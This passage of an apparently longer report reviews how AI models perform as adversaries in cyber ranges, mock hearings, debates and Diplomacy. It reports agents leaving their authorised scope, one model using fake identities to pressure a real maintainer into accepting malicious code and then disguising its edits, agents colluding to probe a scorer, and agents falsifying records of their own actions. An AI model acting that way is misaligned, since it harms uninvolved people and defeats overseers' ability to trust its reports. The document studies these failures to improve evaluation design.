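2. **Plan.** The model picks a next step, such as finding out which other machines it can reach.
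3. **Act.** The model writes a command or a request to a security tool, and the scaffold runs it on the range.
4. **Check.** The agent or a second model compares the output with what the step should have achieved. The result goes into the notes, and the cycle starts again.

Most attacks on an office network go through similar stages. Red secures a foothold on one machine, surveys the network, obtains a more powerful account, moves to another machine (lateral movement) and reaches the target. Each stage depends on the one before, so one early mistake can end the attack.

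### Two routes through a test network

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested lateral movement on a range of Windows machines for Canada's AI safety institute. The first route was a chain of nine tasks from a compromised workstation to a protected file on another machine. The second had ten tasks and went through an intermediate machine, so the agent had to gain higher privileges twice.

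The agents worked in three modes. In the first, a human expert supplied the list of tasks and a test for each one. In the second, the model divided the goal into tasks and set its own tests. In the fully autonomous mode, the model received only the goal and a description of its foothold, and had to map the network before planning. Another copy of the same model judged whether each task was complete.

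The table gives the number of tasks completed in the best run of each kind.

| Model | Route 1, expert plan | Route 1, own plan | Route 1, autonomous | Route 2, expert plan | Route 2, own plan | Route 2, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
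| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | no result | no result | no result | no result |

These results are the best of several runs, so an organiser who runs an agent once should expect weaker ones. The five models are also about a year old.

The expert plan helped most on the first route, where three models finished every task. Sonnet needed 17 minutes and about 129,000 tokens with the plan, compared with 199 minutes and 1.25 million tokens on its own. No model finished the second route in any mode.

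The percentages are hard to compare across modes because a model that made its own plan also decided how many tasks to count. Sonnet completed 16 of its 20 tasks, but the four it missed included reaching the final target. Opus failed only one of its 20 tasks, which was to obtain an administrator's credentials, and then found another way to the file. An organiser who wants to know whether Red won should score the final goal separately from the steps.

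### What stopped the agents

Mamun and colleagues trace the failures to three recurring problems. Agents struggled to run commands reliably on the right machine and under the right account, mishandled credentials, and mistook partial output for success.

Most of this looks like a lack of skill. Agents wrote commands that the machine couldn't parse, then rewrote them until one worked. One set-up task took four attempts and another took nine. Sonnet tried 15 times to get one set of credentials and used about 260,000 tokens on a task it never completed, though its earlier failures had already given it an excuse to stop.

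The mistakes with credentials also suggest overconfidence. Several agents carried on as if they had administrator access after the judge ruled that they did not. In one run, Sonnet reused an old password on a new machine, where it was invalid, and the attack ended. Some of DeepSeek's failures occurred because the service hosting the model kept returning errors, not because of a lack of skill or willingness.

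Reluctance is harder to rule out in the runs that ended early. Some agents stopped when a necessary step appeared to fail, which could be poor judgement or an unwillingness to look for another way. Where the agents failed doesn't help much to distinguish reluctance from inability. Obtaining credentials is one of the hardest parts of the attack and one of the most obviously hostile, so an incapable agent and a reluctant one might both fail there.

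Mamun and colleagues do not report refusals as a cause of failure. In the autonomous mode, the prompt for mapping the network called the model an assistant for "defensive security analysis" and prohibited exploit instructions. This wording may have helped avoid refusals by making the model more willing to start, but it may also have made the map less useful to an attacker. The team published its complete logs, so other researchers could look for refusals and abandoned steps.

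The gain from the expert plan doesn't show how much the model had been holding back, because the plan gave it knowledge as well as encouragement. The plan told the model which tasks to do, in what order and how to recognise success, and the model may not have known enough to write such a plan itself.

### The 32-step range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses a longer attack called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from surveying a corporate network to taking it over completely, and would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In April, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

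Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the rise from the earlier version's three successes to six could easily be chance. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before. AISI's blog announced no newer result for The Last Ones between May and 26 October 2026.

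The developers' safeguards were probably off in these tests. In its account of a later exercise, AISI said that switching off developers' cyber filters was standard practice in its cyber testing. The scores therefore probably reflect what the models can do when no filter stops them partway.

Switching off a filter does not remove habits the model learned in training, so some reluctance could remain. But the three successes in April show that Mythos Preview could complete the whole attack, so a complete lack of ability cannot explain its seven failures. Possible causes include an unlucky early choice, too small a token budget or giving up too soon.

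### Attacks on people outside the exercise

In July, AISI reported that every model it tested had also gone out of bounds, trying to cheat in at least some of the same cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) explains that AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests.

That month, agents in another AISI exercise went much further. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

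In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the agent's actions caused real harm.

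Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). The runs affected one another, so these rates are a rough guide at best. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and they were pursuing the goal AISI had given them. AISI lists several circumstances that made the behaviour more likely. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. Some task prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the scope. But agents also left the scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

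According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid real people or attacks over the internet, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with safety training. A human security tester would be unlikely to take that omission as permission to deceive a stranger, since the authorisation covered only the simulated networks.

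#### Did the model think the people were real?

AISI wrote in August that it could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were still in a fictional exercise. Mythos 5 may have thought the maintainer was part of the simulation and been mistaken about where the scope ended, or it may have known he was real and ignored the scope.

The distinction also matters for four earlier incidents involving Claude models in tests by another evaluator. Anthropic explains that those models had been incorrectly told they were in a simulation without internet access. An agent that attacks a real company after being told this may simply believe it.

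In October, AISI published a follow-up experiment on Mythos 5 in which researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that they then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model attacked just as often. When the researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model agreed that it would and then went ahead.

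Mythos 5 often justified its actions by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards the outcome that lets the model continue. If the model were simply confused, it would probably have made some errors in both directions. A model that has taken many tests might also dismiss the sentence "this person is real" as part of the scenario, but that would not explain why it admitted the harm when asked.

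Anthropic ran its own replay from one point in the original record. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The 83 per cent applies to an agent that had already reached that point, so it is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack in a fresh exercise. But all four models started from the same situation, so the incomplete instructions cannot explain the difference between them.

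### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September, AISI tested whether OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, would do something similar in a simulation, where nobody could be hurt. The simulation included the maintainers of open-source projects. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

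This seems to contradict OpenAI's system card, which describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The evidence includes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks taken from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulation produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol.

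Both results can be right, because the two tests measured different work. Most programming tasks can be finished without touching anything forbidden. In an attack exercise, the model has to break into things and the obvious way is often blocked, so it has many more reasons to leave the scope. Socket, which sells protection against malicious open-source code, points out that good behaviour in OpenAI's tests doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits its results. AISI's test is closer to the work an organiser would need a model to do for Red.

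### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days.

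OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents that began looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident, because the flaw they were told to exploit could not be used to break in. Within hours, the group worked out how to produce valid flags without breaking into anything. The agents did not submit these flags because they believed the scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had no such check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

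METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway, although at least one decided not to take part.

The agents worked hard and cooperated well. Some risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. But they put this effort into getting a passing score rather than breaking into the assigned software, so an exercise that counted it as strong play by Red would reward the wrong behavior.

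Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. An organiser who relies on Red's account to check whether it stayed in scope may therefore need a separate record from the network.

Redwood Research (2026) attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the rest apparently came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The exact counts could change, but based on the records, hundreds of agents almost certainly took part.

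### Effort and respect for scope

Persistence helps an attacker reach its goal, but it can also lead the attacker outside the limits of the exercise. An emulated attacker needs to try hard and stay in scope, and doing one doesn't ensure the other. An attacker that gives up after one failed login makes a weak network look safe, while one that deceives a stranger to get in may harm someone who never agreed to the exercise. Success gained that way is also weak evidence about the defences under test.

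A single score hides the difference, so an organiser needs two:

**in-scope success rate = runs that reach the goal without leaving the scope ÷ all runs**

**breach rate = runs that leave the scope ÷ all runs**

Suppose one agent reaches the goal in 60 of 100 runs but leaves the scope in 25 of those 60, while another reaches it in 40 of 100 and never leaves the scope. The second agent has more successes within scope, 40 to 35, although the first has more overall. The breach rate should also include runs in which Red left the scope and still failed, as Mythos 5 did when the maintainer refused its code.

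The 35 successful runs within scope may understate what the first agent can do, because it might have found a permitted route in the other 25 if the outside one had been closed. A breach rate of zero is stronger evidence of restraint if the agent had the opportunity and skill to leave the scope, because a weak agent may never get far enough to consider deceiving anyone.

#### Whether stronger agents breach more

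Recent evidence suggests that skill at attacking and staying within scope can conflict. In AISI's simulation, Astra left the scope more often than earlier OpenAI models, and it is also a better attacker than Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of the company's easy challenges on real software, up from 14 per cent for Sol. Similarly, AISI found more motivated reasoning in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models.

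A strong attacker can still follow the rules. Mythos 5 stayed within the scope in 34 of its 43 runs. In the Canadian study, Opus 4.5 failed to get the credentials it wanted, but it reached the file by another route on the same range without breaking the rules. Organisers hope to learn about unexpected routes like this one.

#### Real attackers have no scope

The organiser can only authorise attacks on systems it controls and people who have agreed to take part, even if this limit makes Red less realistic. Criminals do deceive software maintainers and attack suppliers, so Mythos 5 arguably behaved more like a real intruder than an agent that stayed in scope would have. To test against such attacks, the organiser can add a simulated supplier to the range and put it in scope, so that Red can be as deceptive as the role requires without involving a stranger. AISI's September simulation shows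 that such an environment can be built.

#### Limits that do not weaken Red

Telling Red to be cautious might reduce breaches, but it might also make Red more timid in its permitted attacks, as happened when Elbaum and Panter added a few words about de-escalation to a wargame. Limits outside the model avoid this problem because they don't require the agent to hold back against permitted targets. AISI is tightening controls on network access and adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during the exercise.

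AISI is also adding checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. Tasks that were impossible, or looked impossible to the agent, contributed to both AISI's own incident and the one at Hugging Face. An ideal Red facing such a task would try the permitted routes thoroughly and then report that none had worked. Most scoreboards would record this as a failure, just as they would for an agent that stopped after its first attempt. An organiser who wants Red to report honestly should therefore count a well-documented report that no permitted route worked as a valid result.

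## Opposing counsel, debaters and negotiators

A model playing opposing counsel can spoil an exercise by admitting where its case is weak, because a real lawyer would not tell an opponent this. By contrast, an attack agent that honestly admits defeat gives the organiser a useful result.

The roles of opposing counsel, debater and negotiator involve little harm and should seldom trigger refusals, but they conflict with other trained habits. The model may have to argue for a conclusion it would reject if asked directly, keep quiet about facts that help the other side, or claim that a client won't accept less than a certain figure when the client gladly would. How well a model plays an attacker is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will play opposing counsel.

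### A landlord's counsel who concedes

Suppose an American tenant withheld $9,000 in rent because her bathroom ceiling leaked, and the landlord sues for the money. The lease requires tenants to report defects by letter. She sent a text message, and a month later a plumber came to the building. Her lawyer gives a model the lease and the messages and asks it to play the landlord's counsel in a practice hearing.

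The model starts well by citing the notice clause. It then concedes that the plumber's visit suggests the landlord knew about the leak. The lawyer crosses notice off his list and spends the rest of the session on how much the rent should come down.

At the real hearing, the landlord's counsel doesn't mention the plumber until the tenant does, then produces a work order that lists only a kitchen tap. The tenant was at work during the visit and can't say what the plumber looked at, and her lawyer has not called him as a witness. The lawyer learned from the rehearsal that notice was a weak point for the landlord, but he could have learned that by asking the model for an ordinary analysis. He did not learn how the other side would defend that point or what evidence he needed to answer it. He may also have advised his client to reject a fair settlement because he thought the issue was safe.

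### What candour requires

Lawyers have duties of honesty, and a model playing one is not a weaker opponent for observing them. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own rules, forbid a lawyer to tell a court anything she knows is false or offer evidence she knows is false. She must also tell the court about binding legal authority directly against her client if the other side has missed it. In an ordinary contested hearing she has no general duty to volunteer harmful facts, and her duty of confidentiality usually prevents her from doing so.

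| What the model does as landlord's counsel | Under the rules | As play |
|---|---|---|
| Argues that the tenant has not proved the landlord knew | Allowed | Strong |
| Cites a binding case that the tenant's lawyer missed, then argues that it doesn't apply | Disclosure required | Strong |
| Brings up the plumber when nobody has asked | Not required | Weak, unless it gains something |
| Says no plumber came, knowing that one did | Forbidden | Out of bounds |

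The rules allow some bluffing in settlement talks. Their official commentary treats a claim about the lowest figure a client would accept as normal bargaining rather than a statement of fact. Counsel may say that the landlord won't settle for less than $8,000 when he would take $5,000, but may not invent a repair bill. A model trained to be honest might refuse to do either.

Advocates also concede hopeless points to gain credibility for the rest of the case. An organiser who counts every concession as a weakness will therefore overstate how weak the model is.

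### Arguing against a measured belief

Research on supervising AI through debate provides the closest direct test of how hard models work toward a goal they oppose. Two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to questions with no agreed answer.

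The researchers started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to take a clear stance on each question five times, and treated the most common answer as the model's prior belief. Then they reworded the questions and kept only the 145 on which no model changed its answer.

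The debates had two formats. In simultaneous debates, neither model could see the other's argument for the current round, and every model argued both sides of each question. In sequential debates, one model chose a side, its opponent took the other, and the second speaker could answer the first within the round. Before choosing, the model read a description of a judge the researchers had designed to disagree with it. Models often switched to the described judge's side, but rarely changed their earlier stance when they had no description. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was told to be objective. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and was told not to concede.

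Carro and colleagues turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their prior beliefs. The researchers then had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, without telling it which side matched the model's belief. GPT-5 preferred the arguments against the belief on relevance, clarity and evidence, even though the models had lower ratings when they argued that side.

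Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and produces more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this carries over to AI. A simpler explanation is that the side a model believed in was usually easier to win. Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5 per cent of its verdicts on simultaneous debates, regardless of who was arguing. One question was whether a judge should take a bribe. If both debaters and Haiku think not, whoever argues against the bribe will tend to win. After the debaters swap sides, each will tend to have won when defending its belief and lost when opposing it, even if it tried equally hard both times. Swapping sides makes the comparison between models fair, but a comparison of their results for and against their beliefs still reflects which side was easier to win.

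One result fits this explanation less well. In the sequential debates, Claude and o3 were about equally persuasive when they defended their beliefs, but Claude's persuasiveness fell much more than o3's when they argued against them. If the judge's leanings were the whole cause, the two should have fallen by about the same amount. Claude may have had particular trouble arguing for positions it rejected, or o3 may be better at arguing hard cases. A better test would take two models that disagree on a question and compare how well each argues for the same side.

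The study gives little reason to think that a model tries less hard whenever it argues for a position it rejects. It can't show whether the model would concede too much, because the instructions ruled out conceding. Carro and colleagues also call their measure of belief relatively weak and used no human judges, and newer models have replaced all four debaters. The judge favoured whichever debater spoke second in the sequential debates, so a model that always has the last word in a practice hearing will look stronger than it is.

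### What courtroom simulations measure

Several research groups have built simulated courts, but none appears to have reported how often a model playing counsel concedes a point or leaves out an argument it could have made.

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) provides the most detailed figures on litigants. In it, GPT-4o conducts a lawsuit by choosing among 13 procedural moves, such as requesting documents, asking for sanctions or offering to settle. A rule-based program calculates the costs, and a simulated judge's rulings are partly random. With settlements counted as half a win, GPT-4o won 43 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a small program trained by trial and error, 57 per cent for a hybrid of GPT-4o and a learning program, and 25 per cent for a set of hand-written rules.

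GPT-4o lost despite scoring high on procedural pressure, which Badhe measures mainly by the costs and burdens a player imposes on its opponent. GPT-4o averaged 15.8 as plaintiff and 5.5 as defendant, while the trained program averaged about 1 on either side. Part of the score is the opponent's fees divided by the player's own, so a player that spends very little can get a huge score without doing much harm. The ranking of players is also doubtful, because a second rating, based on games between every pair of players, puts GPT-4o near the top and the trained program near the bottom. Badhe reports pressure by side, but not wins. Players only choose moves from a list, so GPT-4o had no chance to make a damaging admission in argument.

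Simulations with spoken argument mostly measure something else. *AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) had lawyer agents improve by arguing against each other in a simulated Chinese court, and tested what they had learned with multiple-choice questions. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well its simulated trials predicted real judgments. Human experts also rated the models' responses above those of the real judges and lawyers in many situations. That is encouraging, but a polished speech can still omit the strongest argument. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) simulates a five-stage civil trial with a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge, and reports that the quality of the agents' memory strongly affects the quality of the simulation.

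A model can also be too partisan. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) added a defence lawyer to a system that predicts criminal verdicts, because models leaned towards conviction. Removing the lawyer raised the measured bias from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent, and replacing the lawyer with a general critic raised it to 56.4 per cent. A model told to take a side evidently pushed harder against conviction than one told to criticise. But without constraints to ground the debate, the lawyer "blindly argues for innocence", and the system acquitted too many people. Defending the accused may suit a model's training better than evicting a tenant, so a model acting as a landlord's counsel might not argue as hard.

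Two studies of other courtroom roles bear more directly on the problem of concessions. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models play US Supreme Court justices questioning an advocate. In some tests, the researchers rewrote the advocate's last answer so that she argued for the other side. The simulated justices challenged this less than 10 per cent of the time. Yet their questions were more combative overall than those of the real justices, so an organiser who judged opposition by its tone would have missed the failure. The best models did catch over 80 per cent of the planted errors for seven of ten types of faulty reasoning. One model, gpt-oss-120b, often mistook which side the advocate was on, which would be a worse fault in opposing counsel than in a judge.

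In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built simulated witnesses for lawyers to question. Their scaffold tracks six traits, including composure and agreeableness, as numbers that change with each question, and gives the model these numbers before it answers. At least with this scaffold, witnesses could be cooperative without giving in. When questioners pressed cooperative witnesses to accept personal blame, 297 out of 300 avoided a full admission and stayed in character. None accepted a whole chain of five increasingly accusatory claims, although 27.3 per cent resisted earlier than intended.

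The simulated witnesses may still be too easy to manage. Follow-up questions pinned down evasive witnesses in 93 per cent of cases and got usable testimony from 97.7 per cent of hostile ones. It is unclear whether real witnesses give way so reliably. Vetticaden and colleagues warn that practising against an unrealistically compliant agent may teach the wrong lessons, as it did in the landlord example.

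### Promises and betrayal in Diplomacy

Players rarely win the board game Diplomacy without making deals, which no rule enforces. Seven players, each controlling a power in the Europe of 1901, exchange messages and then secretly write orders for their armies and fleets. All the orders take effect at once.

In June 2025, the American media company Every had language models play Diplomacy against one another. Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes o3 scheming against other models, while Claude often chose peace over victory. The makers' launch post on Product Hunt's *ai diplomacy* page makes a stronger claim, that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. Neither account reports how often the models behaved in these ways.

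*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), the project's fuller paper, supports the contrast only in part. As most models grew stronger on the board, they came to rate the other players as enemies, and Claude Opus 4 was the exception. But the researchers measured broken promises for only four models, and neither Claude nor o3 was among them. The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi K2, and depended heavily on what the model had promised.

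| Model | Promises of neutrality broken | Defence | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Many of the broken promises that Duffy and colleagues call betrayals may have been accidents. They counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and under the basic instructions Mistral Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9 per cent of the time. Leaving a unit in place usually breaks a promise to join an attack, though it usually keeps a promise of neutrality. The models also wrote many orders that the game rejected as invalid. The sample was eight games per model, and the GPT-4o judges that identified and checked promises agreed only moderately in a reliability test.

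Warnings reduced the passivity. Mistral Small's share of orders to stay put fell to 40.8 per cent when the researchers told it that nearly every such order was a wasted turn, and to 24.1 per cent when they told it more bluntly that staying put had a win rate of zero.

Despite its reputation as a schemer, o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew, and it finished only slightly ahead of Kimi K2. When the researchers removed negotiation from the game, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points and became statistically significant. This result fits Duffy and colleagues' earlier suspicion that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, but it could also mean that Kimi K2 gained more from negotiating than o3 did.

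Training for honesty does not reliably prevent betrayal either. Meta's Cicero, an earlier system built for Diplomacy, beat human experts, and its developers said they had trained it to be largely honest. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) found from its game records that it had made commitments it never meant to keep and had attacked allies once they were no longer useful. Claude's peaceful record does not carry over to every game, since Claude Sonnet 4 often broke its word in Payne's nuclear crises.

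There is less evidence on legal bargaining than on board games, and bluffing about a settlement figure is quite different from betraying an ally in a game. *Adversarial Negotiation Dynamics in Generative Language Models* sets open-source models against each other in simulated contract negotiations, but mainly to expose weaknesses such as biased or legally problematic text. To test for bluffing, a researcher could give a model playing a landlord's lawyer a secret minimum of $5,000, then record how often it reveals that figure and how quickly its offers fall to it when the tenant's lawyer simply asks for a fair deal.

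## Measuring whether a weak adversary is unwilling or unable

A model playing the landlord's lawyer might reveal its secret minimum of $5,000 because it is unwilling to bluff or because it can't keep a secret. The organiser sees the same mistake either way, but better instructions may fix only the unwillingness.

Evidence from party games suggests that weak adversaries are often at least partly unable. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games in which the rules alone decide who wins. In two of them, Chameleon and Spyfall, most players share a secret that they must hint at without revealing, and half of the models revealed it. The models that kept the secret most often also tended to do well on a written test about what the people in a conversation know (correlations of 0.85 and 0.91 for the two games). Keeping the secret was less strongly correlated with general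 knowledge (0.34 to 0.51). The models that revealed the secret may therefore have lost track of what the other players knew. However, ten models is a small sample, and none of them was a leading model of 2026.

### Causes of weak play and their signs

At least eight things can make Red play badly.

| Cause | What the organiser would see |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Refusals, or missing steps, where the answer would work in the real world |
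| Values that shape the plan | Complete plans that avoid hurting anyone, and stronger plans once the harm is gone |
| An agreeable default manner | Concessions and bad bargains even in harmless roles |
| Imitation of historical texts | The same famous moves whatever the state of the game |
| An unspecified goal | Cautious play that changes sharply once the brief defines winning |
| A harder seat in the game | Every player does worse there, even one that moves at random |
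| Lack of ability | Illegal moves and failed commands in either seat and under any wording |
| A biased adjudicator | Sound plans that fail under one judge and succeed under another |

These signs overlap. GPT-5-mini accepted 81 per cent of the bargaining offers that gave it less than half of the tokens at stake. That looks agreeable, but accepting a small share can also be sensible if holding out might leave a player with nothing.

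Organisers can easily miss imitation until they change the situation. League and Dawson report that, in a set of Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

Values are a likely cause when models make different choices in a problem they can all understand. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models short dilemmas, such as whether a defence minister should limit autonomous weapons while a rival decides the same thing. In the dilemmas where each player always does better by betraying the other, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. The difficulty of the problem can hardly explain such a gap. If Opus made the same choices when playing Red, it would regularly give up an advantage.

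The rules of a game can also produce behaviour that looks like a trait of the model. *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark in which two models fight a war with limited information, at first seemed to show that nuclear deterrence failed. The paper withdraws that claim because launches resolve secretly and the game's mechanics accounted for most of the effect.

### Changing one thing at a time

An organiser can separate these causes by changing one part of the exercise and keeping everything else the same.

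#### Swap the sides

If the model does equally badly when it plays Blue in the same scenario against the same opponents, the hostile role is probably not the cause. He et al. rated models separately on each side of their hidden-role games. In Resistance, where hidden spies try to sabotage a team's missions, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of any model on the loyal side (1296) but only a middling one as a spy (1076). They also calculated the gap between the sides when every player moves at random, which shows how far the rules favour one side.

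Random play does not correct for differences in the skills each role needs. A defender can do well by recognising a known weakness, while an attacker has to build a working attack. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) conjectures that language models are better suited to defence for roughly this reason. So a model that defends better than it attacks may still be trying equally hard at both.

#### Replace the hostile words

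The organiser rewrites the brief so that the "attacker" becomes "Player A" and the payroll database becomes "node 14", but keeps the moves, information and payoffs the same. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses this design, keeping the player's persona and the payoffs fixed while describing the choice in standard game-theory, moral or risk terms.

Wording can have a large effect on how often models cooperate. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that they cooperate about 31 percentage points more often when a game is presented as sharing with friends than when the same game is presented as business. The estimate covers three models and relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications, so new experiments might give a different figure.

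If a model plays differently after its prompt is rewritten, hostility isn't necessarily the cause, because almost any rewrite can change play. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) asked five models, all now obsolete, for advice in a crisis over disputed territory. Prompts that meant the same thing produced different advice even with the randomness setting at zero. For most of the models, rewording changed the answers more than ordinary randomness did.

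The organiser therefore needs at least two neutral versions, and the hostile version's results must differ from those of both neutral versions by more than the neutral results differ from each other. Yi and colleagues ran a similar check in their study of fictional villains. Changing the instruction from "You are playing the role of" to "You are the character of" moved the average score at each moral level by at most 0.06 points. The score dropped by more than 0.5 points from paragons to villains with either wording, so this change in wording does not explain the drop.

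Labels meant to be neutral can affect which action a model chooses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests whether models favour an action because of the letter attached to it. An organiser can control for this by swapping the letters in half of the games.

Neutral wording also removes useful information. A model that is given only the label "node 14" can't apply its training on payroll systems, so the neutral version may understate its ability. Country names carry information too. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of their eight models chose nuclear options most often when the acting state was North Korea. Removing the name would remove any reluctance to play that government, but it would also keep the model from using what it learned in training about how that government behaves.

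#### Vary only the stated goal

One test is to run two groups of games with the same scenario and define winning in only one group's brief. If Red does much better with the definition, the original brief was probably too vague. GPT-5.2's reversal in Payne's crisis games can't be attributed to the change in goal alone, because other things changed too.

Stating a goal gives the model information about how the game works and also encourages it to try harder. To separate these effects, the organiser could explain the scoring in both briefs and tell only one group to maximise its score.

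#### Compare with the best possible play

For some small games, mathematicians can calculate the best strategy. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) pairs a language model with a program that plays the optimal strategy in a simulated market. GPT-4, an old model, consistently found the optimum. If a model can solve a market problem but plays badly when the same problem is presented as a war, that is probably not because it lacks general strategic ability.

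Counting correct moves is not enough, because a few serious errors can matter more than many harmless ones. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) compared two small programs on a game with a known best move in every position. The program trained to copy the best moves chose them more often, but the one trained by playing the game won more.

Most wargames and security exercises have no known best strategy. Even when one is known, Red's failure to match it shows that Red is weak but not why.

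### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. A model plays many rounds of one exercise and receives a score out of 100.

| Seat | Neutral labels | Hostile labels |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 70 | Not measured |
| Attacker | 68 | 52 |

The effects of the seat and of the labels are then:

**seat effect = 70 − 68 = 2 points**

**label effect = 68 − 52 = 16 points**

The middle score of 68 shows that the model can attack almost as well as it defends. Hostile wording in the brief accounts for 16 of the 18 points between its defending score of 70 and its lowest attacking score of 52. An organiser who had only those two scores might conclude that the model is 18 points worse at attacking than at defending.

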